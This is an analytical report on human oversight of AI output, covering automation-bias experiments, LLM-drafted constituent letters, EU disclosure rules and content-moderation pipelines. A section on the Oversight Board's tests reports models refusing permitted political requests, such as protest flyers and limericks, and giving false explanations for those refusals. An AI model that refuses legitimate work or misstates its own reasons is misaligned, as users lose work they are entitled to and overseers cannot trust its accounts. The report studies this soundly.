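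The sceptics' advantage probably also depends on the error rate. In the experiment, four of the seven suggestions were wrong (57 per cent), far more than an organisation would tolerate in a tool it used every day. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30 per cent of wrong suggestions and overrides 20 per cent of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 50 per cent and overrides 10 per cent. At the experiment's error rate, the sceptic is wrong in 26 per cent of cases and the enthusiast in 33 per cent. If only 5 per cent of suggestions are wrong, the sceptic is wrong in about 21 per cent of cases and the enthusiast in 12 per cent. An employer who recruited sceptics because of this experiment might therefore end up with more errors.

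The type of error affected detection more than any of the three conditions did. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to apply the task's definitions. In the formula, *a* was therefore 18 per cent for swapped digits and 69 per cent for errors of definition. One suggestion was technically correct, but recognising this required knowledge of two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants judged it correctly. A ministry that tests its reviewers with typing errors will therefore greatly overestimate how well they catch false rules.

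Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of these mistakes people would have made without one. The figure for errors of definition may be low more because definitions are difficult than because people deferred to the suggestions.

The task also differs greatly from political judgement. Experts had established the correct value of each emissions figure in advance, and the rules for finding it were at the bottom of the screen. In moderation, a system might label a post about a minister as a threat when the reviewer thinks it is a crude joke. Competent reviewers may disagree about such a post even after discussing it, which leaves no agreed value of *p* to use in calculations. The reviewer may also have feelings about the minister that they would not have about a company's electricity use. The finding about effort seems more likely to carry over, since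 disagreeing takes longer than agreeing in most review tools.

### Experts with wrong advice

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the medical imaging paper summarises, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.

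Mammograms have more than two possible ratings, so the formula fits these numbers only if *a* and *o* stand for the readers' error rates after wrong and right suggestions. The system alone would have been wrong in 12 of 40 cases, or 30 per cent. The formula gives an error rate of about 38 per cent for the inexperienced readers and about 29 per cent for the very experienced ones. On these figures, a hospital would have made fewer errors by using the suggestions directly than by having inexperienced readers review them, and review by very experienced readers was barely worthwhile. The comparison is only an illustration, because the experiment planted many more errors than a hospital would accept, but this should have favoured the readers by giving them more errors to catch.

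The pathology experiment found a much smaller effect. Experts changed their judgement enough to cross the threshold of interest in only 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice. In 29 of these, they corrected an initial error after seeing correct advice, and in the other 38, they abandoned a correct judgement after seeing wrong advice. The automation-bias rate of 7 per cent is those 38 as a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the advice was right or agreed with the expert. The rate must be higher among cases in which the expert was initially right and the advice was wrong.

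The two experiments also differ in when the suggestion appeared. The pathologists saw it after giving their own estimate, which they then had some reason to defend. Dratsch's radiologists gave only one rating, with the suggestion in view. An official who opens a finished draft is in the radiologists' position, so their figures are the more worrying precedent for her.

Most of these experiments also measure only errors of commission, but there is some older medical evidence on omission. According to the medical imaging paper, incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection led readers to miss cancers that they had found when reading unaided. This is closer to the situation of a moderator working from a queue than anything in the emissions experiment.

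### Friend or foe

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined how training and knowledge of AI relate to automation bias in national security. The experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

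People with the least background in AI changed their answers in response to the algorithm 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI and more knowledge shows them its limits. However, these figures measure how often people switched, and switching to correct advice is not an error. The upper end of the range is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

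People were also more likely to switch in the harder rounds, which had less time or a more obscured image, by about 3.5 percentage points on the algorithm's advice and about 4 points on the analyst's. Much of the apparent deference to machines may therefore be a willingness to take any help when the task is hard. People switched most often for a human analyst described as having extensive training, but if the adviser was described as still in training, they preferred the algorithm.

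In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the image contained enough information to find the answer, the estimated chance of switching to wrong AI advice was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. The paper also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Neither pair of figures exactly matches *a* in the formula, because people who had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI system agreed with it are not counted as switching, although they would have accepted its suggestion anyway.

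Kahn and colleagues think that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap. The cadets paid more attention to what they learned about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when it had been tested extensively as when it was still in training, whereas this made almost no difference to the comparison group. But the cadets were also better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. The public identified 52 per cent, when guessing between the two options would give about 50 per cent, and changing a guess because of advice is hardly a failure of judgement. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two surveys were three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time. The experiment supports the idea that competence protects reviewers, but it does not show that a training course would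 produce the same result.

### Selective deference

A reviewer may follow a system more readily when its suggestion fits what she already believes about the person concerned. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw predictions of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more than a human expert's, so the experiments found no automation bias in the sense of special deference to machines. But in the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

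An average value of *a* would conceal this pattern. If a reviewer saw equal numbers of wrong suggestions about two groups and accepted 40 per cent for one and 80 per cent for the other, the organisation would record 60 per cent. With political speech, reviewers might check a suggested removal less carefully when they dislike the speaker's party. The teacher experiments make this plausible but did not test it.

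Hiring raises the same concern. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), on recruiters' use of generative AI, cites an experiment by Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and Caliskan which found, according to its title, that biased LLM recommendations "alter human decision making". *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026), by contrast, stresses the importance of human oversight for reducing bias. It compared gender bias on a real recruitment platform when recruiters searched by hand, when an AI system matched candidates to jobs, and when the two worked together. The two conclusions are compatible, because a person can correct a system's bias where her own judgement is fairer and reinforce it where she shares the prejudice.

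### Rejecting good advice

People also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, even with evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans overall. Madhavan and Wiegmann reported that people penalise a machine expert more heavily than a human one for the same error rate.

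Aversion to automation can be as dangerous as deference to it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

Kahn and colleagues report that in their experiment both cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. The researchers say they analysed only rounds in which the AI system contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet 702 people with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce only 1,560 rounds with advice in total, fewer than the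 1,592 analysed for the public. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the system agreed with the participant's first answer. Since the researchers count advice as followed only if the participant switched, someone who was right, was told so by the system and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice. They also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

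In the formula, automation bias raises *a* and algorithm aversion raises *o*. The same reviewer can show both, and may approve a fluently worded false rule and then change a correct but unfamiliar one. A general warning to distrust the system could lower *a* but raise *o*, so an organisation that measures only missed errors will not notice if the warning has made its decisions worse.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed better with AI help than with conventional resources, whether they used the AI system for a first or a second opinion. But clinicians working with the system did not clearly outperform the system alone. Reviews also found that clinicians who use LLMs perform better on average than clinicians alone on several measures, but results differed greatly between studies and there was a substantial risk of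 publication bias.

A reviewer using a tool can therefore make fewer errors than she would alone but still more than the tool would. Suppose she would be wrong in 15 per cent of cases by herself and the tool is wrong in 10 per cent. If she accepts 80 per cent of its errors and overrides 3 per cent of its correct answers, the two together are wrong in 10.7 per cent. An organisation that wants to justify the tool will naturally compare this rate with the reviewer's own, but it has to compare it with the tool's to test whether human review reduces errors.

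Explaining a suggestion to the reviewer does not reliably prevent automation bias. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, also described in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. An LLM's explanation can also repeat the error. If the draft wrongly states that only homeowners qualify, the explanation probably will too.

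The reviewer can do better than both the tool and her own unaided judgement only if she knows something the tool does not in the cases where it is wrong. The official might remember that the grant opened to tenants in April, before anyone updated the briefing pack. If she instead checks the draft against the same outdated pack the tool used, the two will agree, and she will approve the false rule however carefully she reads.

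## AI-drafted replies and public statements

An approver in a political office often has information that the drafting tool lacks. She may have been in the room when the politician changed his mind about a bill, or remember the constituent from a visit last spring. This knowledge can improve a letter only if something in front of her brings it to mind, and an office that answers thousands of messages may show her only a finished draft.

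### From the letter to the signature

In an invented case, Ruth Carey writes to her member of parliament about the number 42 bus, which the council wants to withdraw. She takes it to dialysis three times a week. She asks whether he will oppose the withdrawal and whether anyone can help her with travel if it goes ahead. His office uses an LLM for its correspondence.

Software first sorts the letter. Ruth copied her opening paragraph from a campaign group's website, so the software groups her letter with 600 others that begin the same way, and the office prepares one reply for all of them. She mentions the dialysis only in her third paragraph. An approver who reads the shared reply will find nothing wrong with it, because it answers the campaign well.

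Sorting also affects what politicians believe about their constituents. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which researchers emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators letters written by either humans or GPT-3. The response rates differed by only 2 per cent, so the offices evidently did not treat the GPT-3 letters as spam. Six hundred letters about a bus may come from 600 passengers or from one person with an LLM. In testimony to the US Congress, *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, Ohio State University political scientist Neblo (2025) warns that badly designed AI tools can give the most weight to the loudest or most automated voices.

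In the next step, *retrieval*, the tool searches the member's speeches, votes and old letters for his position. It finds a speech from last autumn in which he promised to fight every cut to rural buses. In March he told a local radio station that he would accept the closure if the council ran a minibus that passengers could book, but the search cannot find the interview because nobody transcribed it.

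The LLM then drafts a reply, and a caseworker edits it. He corrects the name of the council and makes the opening warmer. Both changes improve the letter, but they also make it look as though someone has checked it. The chief of staff approves the letter from a clean copy, so she cannot tell which sentences the caseworker verified and which he merely left alone. Software then adds the member's signature, and Ruth can quote every line to a newspaper as his word.

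| In the letter | Type of error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| "The council has set aside £250,000 to help affected passengers." | Invented fact | The council's budget |
| "I will raise this with the transport minister before the end of the month." | Promise nobody authorised | The member or his diary |
| "I remain opposed to any closure." | Changed position | The radio interview |
| Nothing about dialysis or help with travel | Omission | Ruth's letter |

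The chief of staff would need a different source to catch each error, and the draft points her to none of them. She could look up the budget if the figure struck her as odd. The promise is harder to catch because it becomes false only at the end of the month, if nobody has told the member to speak to the minister. She has to delete it or put the conversation in his diary. An LLM will plausibly write such promises often, since they are common in politicians' letters. The omission is the hardest to catch because there is no sentence to check. She would have to read Ruth's letter before the draft and decide what a good answer would contain.

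In Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026), the Republican state representative Nick Hoheisel says that chatbots have given him false information. He describes pasting language from a bill into a chatbot to find out which other states have enacted it.

### 120 people at a legislator's desk

Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, tested how a finished draft changes this work. They asked 120 people in the United States who listed politics as a hobby to answer three emails each, as if they worked for a legislator. Forty wrote unaided, 40 could call up suggestions of about a sentence, five at a time, and 40 could press a button to get a whole draft. GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, generated all the suggestions and drafts.

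| | Unaided | Sentence suggestions | Whole drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for three emails | 16.4 minutes | 15.8 minutes | 8.5 minutes |
| Share of the final text that the participant wrote | 100% | 49% | 24% |
| Average length of a reply | 116 words | 91 words | 88 words |
| Readers' rating of helpfulness (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Sentence suggestions saved almost no time, probably because participants still had to plan the reply and also had to choose between suggestions. Whole drafts cut the time roughly in half. Participants sent 31 of the 120 drafts unchanged and threw away only two. They also felt less strongly that they had written the emails. Most were happy to use such a tool for their own email but less comfortable with their legislators using it to answer them.

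The ratings in the last row come from a separate group of 1,000 readers. They gave only 0.24 to boilerplate that real legislators had sent in an earlier study, and 0.62 to unedited GPT-3 drafts. Half of the readers saw a label on the AI-assisted replies saying that an AI tool had generated parts of them. With the label, the rating fell from 0.69 to 0.65 for edited drafts and from 0.62 to 0.56 for unedited ones. Fu and colleagues say only that the label "may have" lowered the ratings, and report a p-value of 0.07 for the second drop. But the test statistic they give (2.67 with 995 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.008, so the label probably did lower the ratings of unedited drafts.

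None of these measures shows whether a reply was correct. Readers judged whether it was "helpful and reasonable", but they could not know what the legislator thought. The researchers chose letters on familiar topics that were not overtly polarising, and participants were not writing for a real legislator whose voting record they could misrepresent. The letter to Ruth would probably have scored well because it is kind, specific and mentions a sum of money.

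### Trust in the reply and trust in the politician

Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, who both worked on the staff experiment, also studied readers' trust in two experiments described in The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023). In the first, each participant saw four replies to a constituent: one written by a person with AI support, one generated by AI under strong human oversight, one generated by AI alone, and either an ordinary human reply or boilerplate. Participants then rated the statement that "the legislator can be trusted". Ratings were low for boilerplate and much higher for replies with AI involvement, particularly if a human had taken part. The second experiment compared relevant AI drafts with irrelevant ones, because models were still prone to error.

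The GovLab concludes that generative AI increases constituents' trust. But it clearly contrasts AI-drafted replies with boilerplate, so an office that already writes individual replies may gain much less. The GovLab's types of reply also match those in Fu and colleagues' reader study one for one, so the two results probably should not count as independent evidence.

Measuring trust after a single letter also has limits. *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025), an experiment with Chinese citizens and civil servants, used AI to make officials' replies more polite, empathetic and clear. It asked participants how much a single reply contributed to their trust, because trust in government builds up over many exchanges. If Ruth's member never speaks to the minister, the letter will eventually lower her trust, despite raising it at first.

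Neblo's testimony of December 2025 suggests that people want discussion with members of Congress rather than better letters. In his survey of 1,001 American adults, more than 70 per cent said that people like them would like to discuss important issues with members. Of those who had not contacted their representative, more than 40 per cent thought that members did not care about their concerns, and about 35 per cent thought that members would not change their minds. Only 21 per cent of respondents expected an AI chatbot on a member's website to be effective. The chatbot was also the only one of eight proposed forms of contact that most respondents did not expect to use.

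The survey figures do not cover letters that staff draft with AI, which differ from chatbots, but Neblo's argument still applies to them. He wants AI to be "a subsidy for human attention, not a substitute". He accepts a customer-service model for tasks like finding a missing Social Security cheque or booking a Capitol tour, but thinks it fails for political representation, where citizens want to be partners. Ruth's letter makes both kinds of request. She wants help with travel, which the office can treat as a service, and she wants the member to consider her situation when he decides about the bus. The eight minutes that participants saved on three emails would help with the second request only if someone spent them on constituents.

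### Newer models, fewer edits

People may edit drafts from current models less than Fu's participants edited GPT-3's. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults each to write paragraphs about three political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers had to edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it in 23 per cent of cases, usually very slightly, whereas Fu's participants changed or discarded about three quarters of their drafts.

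The tasks differ, since Röttger's writers had already written a paragraph of their own and were not replying to anyone. But they were unusually well placed to notice if the AI version misstated their opinion, because they had just expressed it themselves. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

Other people read the writers' own versions and the AI versions without knowing which was which. Even when the researchers excluded AI versions that writers liked less than their own, readers rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. They also detected less anger. Writers generally objected to the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, yet they had approved texts that did so.

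An average shift of 4.5 points may not matter much in one letter, but people whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence with AI, compared with under 3 for people who already seemed confident. AI may therefore change a politician's meaning more if he is deliberately cautious than if he is blunt.

The size of the shift also depended on what the writer gave the model. Across 20 qualities that readers rated on a scale, the average shift was about 10 points when the writer supplied only bullet points or a number for agreement, and about 5 points when the model rewrote the writer's full paragraph. An office that stores its position on the 42 bus as "opposed, with conditions" should therefore expect more distortion than one that gives the model the member's full statement.

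Röttger and colleagues also tested ways to reduce these effects. In a second study, 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing and again before choosing a version. Some of the pop-ups warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly help either. Using a specially trained scoring model to select among several drafts reduced the distortion, but writers accepted the selected drafts less often. When the distortion was greater, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more and found their texts more persuasive. An office that chooses its AI tool by asking constituents which replies they like could therefore end up with the one that misrepresents its member most.

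AI drafting can also distort a position towards neutrality. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), which mentions that people have used LLMs to generate speeches in the British parliament, compared essays written with different amounts of AI involvement. It reports a 70 per cent change in stance, from for or against to neutral, with extensive AI use. The results may differ from Röttger's because his models received a definite opinion and expressed it firmly, while a model that writes most of an essay with less direction defaults to a balanced view. If so, a tool used in a member's office may overstate the member's position when it finds one, and may weigh both sides of an issue on which the member campaigned when it doesn't.

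### When the draft changes the author's mind

Writing with an AI system can also change what the author thinks. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, while the others got a suggested continuation from GPT-3 whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made GPT-3 argue to one group that social media is good and to the other that it is bad.

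Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue for the side their assistant favoured. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Attitudes shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which researchers usually call a small effect.

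Convenience explains some of the change in the texts, because people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more. But people who took four to six minutes also wrote differently from the unaided group, and on average participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Only 30 per cent of those whose view the assistant opposed said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10 per cent of those whose view it supported.

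The experiment shows what a deliberately one-sided assistant can do within a few minutes, but not how long the effect lasts. Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which people were unlikely to have entrenched views, and they did not ask for participants' opinions beforehand, to avoid committing them to a position. A later paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, reports two preregistered experiments on more contested subjects with 2,582 people. Attitudes again shifted after people wrote with a biased assistant. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

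*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026), which draws on interviews with 19 people and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions, found that reading AI suggestions and deciding whether to accept them replaced thinking up points of one's own. Writers still felt in full control because they could, in principle, always edit the text. A chief of staff with a finished draft can also change every word, and may feel the same control whether or not she edits it.

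The risk for a political office is probably greatest on new issues. A member who has campaigned on rural buses for a decade is unlikely to change his mind because of a suggested sentence. But when 50 letters arrive about a proposal he has never considered, a caseworker may ask the tool for a reply before anyone has asked the member. The draft has to take some position, the caseworker finds it reasonable, and the next search of past letters retrieves it as the office's view.

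### Drafts about foreign governments

Some models are also reluctant to criticise certain governments. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models in March 2026. The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It sent each model seven requests about each of four targets per place, such as the president or the government as a whole, and repeated each request five times. Of the 14,000 requests, 13,524 produced a usable response. The requests were in English and came from Australia, through the interface that software developers use.

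Two of the seven requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14 per cent of these requests for the freer places and 34 per cent for the restrictive ones, though the models differed greatly.

| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
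| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, refused roughly four in ten requests about the freer places and two in three about the restrictive ones. The Board's separate breakdown for Taiwan contradicts some of these figures. For example, it shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of requests, although the Board reports elsewhere that this model refused none. The labels of six models appear to be swapped in the breakdown.

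Restrictive laws cannot fully explain the refusals. Taiwan has strong protections for speech but still had the fifth-highest refusal rate, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about it, compared with 7.5 per cent of those about the other four free places. The Board could not determine whether the pattern came from training data, later adjustments to the models or deliberate restrictions. The models' own explanations are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes claimed it could not make protest flyers about any political leader, yet it produced all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles.

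These figures may not apply to a foreign ministry's statements, because they come from flyers and limericks and because companies change their models often. They are best taken as a reason for an office to test its own tool. The office could ask the tool for a statement condemning the arrest of a journalist in Saudi Arabia and for the same statement about Chile, several times each, and compare the results.

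An outright refusal does little damage, since the staffer sees it and writes the text herself. But the Oversight Board also counted a flyer as a refusal if it was neutral or praised its target. An approver could easily miss the equivalent in an official statement, because mild language about a foreign government sounds like ordinary diplomacy. If a minister wanted to condemn an arrest and the draft merely "notes it with concern", the draft misstates her position, and only someone who knows what she wanted to say will notice. The office can guard against this by writing down the criticism it wants to make before it asks for a draft.

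Advice to constituents needs similar care. When the models did give an opinion, it was more likely to be that there were no good reasons to join a protest if the government was restrictive, and 57 per cent of those answers mentioned risk in their reasoning. That caution may be sensible, but a constituent who asks about a demonstration against the Thai government should get the representative's own advice rather than a model's default that nobody in the office chose.

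### Who answers for the text

Once the letter goes out under his name, the member should answer to Ruth for all of it, just as the ministry should answer to the tenant who asked about the heating grant. This is especially true of the promise, because only he can keep it or take it back. Inside the office, whoever maintains the record of positions should answer for the missing radio interview, and whoever designed the approval step for not putting Ruth's letter next to the draft. A legislature is in a similar position when it votes to adopt text written by an AI system. In November 2023, the legislature of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law written entirely by an LLM, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024). The members who voted for it answer for it as they would for any other law.

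In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

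The Moffatt decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a company and its customer. A citizen who loses money because of a public body's wrong letter may face stricter rules for getting compensation. But no employee had read the chatbot's answer before Moffatt relied on it, so an office whose staff approve each letter has even less reason to blame the software.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a government buys the text. In 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the system that penalises jobseekers. The consulting firm Deloitte had written it for about A$440,000. A University of Sydney academic noticed that the review cited works that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the final instalment of its fee, and the department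 said the recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte wrote the report and faced a consequence. But the department had accepted and published it, even though a false reference is one of the easiest errors to catch, because a reader only has to look for the cited work. Readers use references to check a report, so false ones also cast doubt on passages that nobody has examined.

### Disclosure and the human review exemption

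In the European Union, human review can also remove a legal duty to disclose the use of AI. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires organisations to disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-altered if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, the duty lapses only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The article does not cover the letter to Ruth, because the office sends it to her rather than publishing it, but would normally cover a press release about the same bus route.

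The article does not define how thorough the review must be. The first draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling AI content, from December 2025, proposed that organisations relying on the exemption keep a record of who holds editorial responsibility, how they organise the review and when they approved the final version. Such a record would help an investigator find the right person to question, but it would not show whether that person had read the text.

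A cursory approval should arguably count. The article still requires somebody to hold editorial responsibility, so the public has someone to question. Newspapers also print agency copy after a quick look, and nobody checks how long their editors spend reading it. A minimum reading time would be easy to fake.

The wording of the article favours the opposite view. It requires both review and editorial responsibility. If a single click counted as review, the review requirement would add almost nothing, since any organisation can claim editorial responsibility for a text it publishes under its own name. The more sensible reading is that a review counts only if it could have changed the text. For that, the reviewer needs the same authority, information, time and competence that make it fair to blame an approver. The number of edits would be a poor test, because a good draft may need none, and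 the caseworker who improved the greeting in Ruth's letter missed all four errors.

Organisations have a motive to claim the exemption, because disclosure can reduce trust in them. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, found that not every disclosure has this effect, though they tested only 40 news readers. The penalties may not offset this motive. A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. But each member state decides to what extent it fines public authorities, so the threat of a fine may be weaker for a ministry than for a newspaper.

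Experience in the United States gives little reason to expect campaigns to disclose AI use voluntarily. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) examined the websites, emails and posts of 12,977 candidates and found that detectable AI content had increased significantly and that campaigns frequently did not disclose it. Nearly half of the states prohibit certain AI content in elections or require candidates to disclose it, yet candidates in those states did not produce measurably less AI content. They did not necessarily break the law, because most of the state laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, and an ordinary fundraising email written by an LLM is not deceptive in that sense.

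### Rules for staff

Governments and legislatures also set rules for their own staff. The British government's *AI Playbook*, from February 2025, tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. It recognises that people cannot review every answer from a live chatbot, so departments have to rely on testing and monitoring there instead. A letter does not need this exception if it can wait an hour for an official to review it.

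The US House of Representatives began with tighter limits. In June 2023, its administrators allowed staff to use only the paid version of ChatGPT, with privacy settings on, and only for research and evaluation, not regular work. They also told staff not to paste in text that wasn't already public. This rule would have kept Ruth's letter out of the tool, since constituents' letters are not public. The House adopted a broader AI policy in September 2024.

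Other legislatures have left the matter to individual members. In March 2026, Startland News reported that Kansas lawmakers were using chatbots with no checks on responsible use. Hoheisel had introduced a bill creating a task force to study AI and advise the legislature, but he said the bill would not advance that session.

Rules about approved tools and confidential data protect Ruth's privacy, and a general duty of human control means somebody must approve the reply to her. An office still has to decide what the approver sees. For this letter, the approver would need Ruth's original message, the member's latest position with its date, a source for the £250,000 and the name of whoever will arrange the conversation with the minister.

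## Human reviewers in AI-assisted platform moderation

A political office can read every letter before sending it, but a large platform cannot review every post. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) explains that people publish billions of items a day on Facebook and Instagram, more than even thousands of reviewers could check. Software therefore selects the posts that reviewers see.

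### From detection to penalty

A nurse might post, "Minister, you closed our ward. In November we bury you." She means that voters will vote the minister out in the November election, but a classifier or a hurried stranger could take it for a death threat.

The process begins with *detection*, when either software flags a post or another user reports it. In 2023, Meta said that for most types of violation its technology found more than 90 per cent of the content the company acted on before anyone reported it. User reports have probably become more important since January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would wait for a report before acting on less severe violations (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). If one party's supporters report every insult and the other's report none, Meta will mostly examine posts from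 the side that reports less.

A model then gives the post a *score*. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, one model makes the prediction and a separate system acts on it, sometimes by showing the post to fewer people instead of deleting it. If the nurse's post scores 0.71 as a threat, this does not necessarily mean that 71 per cent of posts with that score are threats. Staff can only find the real share by checking a sample, and it may change when a campaign introduces new slogans.

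The *threshold* determines whether a person reviews a post. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) limits automatic removal to near-certain violations. Meta later began using LLMs to take posts out of the review queue when it is sure they break no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If the system removes posts above 0.95 and clears those below 0.30, the nurse's post goes to a reviewer. If a manager lowers the upper threshold to 0.70 in the last week of the campaign, the system removes the post without review. In January 2025, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's filters would instead need much higher confidence before removing anything.

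Meta ranks posts in the *queue* by potential harm, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation, rather than by order of arrival. The nurse has 200 followers, so her post may rank low even though an alleged threat is serious.

A reviewer who is unsure about a difficult post can pass it to a specialist, a step moderators call *escalation*. Meta also has a separate channel for reviewing probable mistakes, called HIPO (High-Impact False Positive Override). A case summary on CYRILLA, an online database of digital-rights law, lists what moves a post up that queue: a sensitive topic, a high chance that the system was wrong, a large expected audience, and the identity of the person or group that posted it. This ranking gives political speech a better chance of review than the ordinary queue, which favours posts that probably break a rule. But HIPO review happens only "where capacity allows", and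 the nurse's small audience lowers her post's priority here too.

The last step is the *penalty*. Besides removing the post, a platform may restrict or disable the account. If the penalty is based on several violations, any mistake in the earlier decisions affects it too. If a reviewer wrongly treats the nurse's post as a threat, that ruling can count against her the next time she is accused of breaking the rules, and whoever reviews her account then may see only a record of violations.

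### Why capacity sets the human role

Suppose a platform's systems flag one million posts a day and the platform employs 100 reviewers. If each reviewer spends 30 seconds on a post and works for eight hours without a break, each sees 960 posts a day. Together they see 96,000, or 9.6 per cent of the flagged posts.

| Reviewers | Time per post | Posts reviewed in a day | Share of one million flags |
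|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 seconds | 96,000 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 2 minutes | 24,000 | 2.4% |
| 50 | 30 seconds | 48,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,042 | 30 seconds | about 1,000,000 | 100% |

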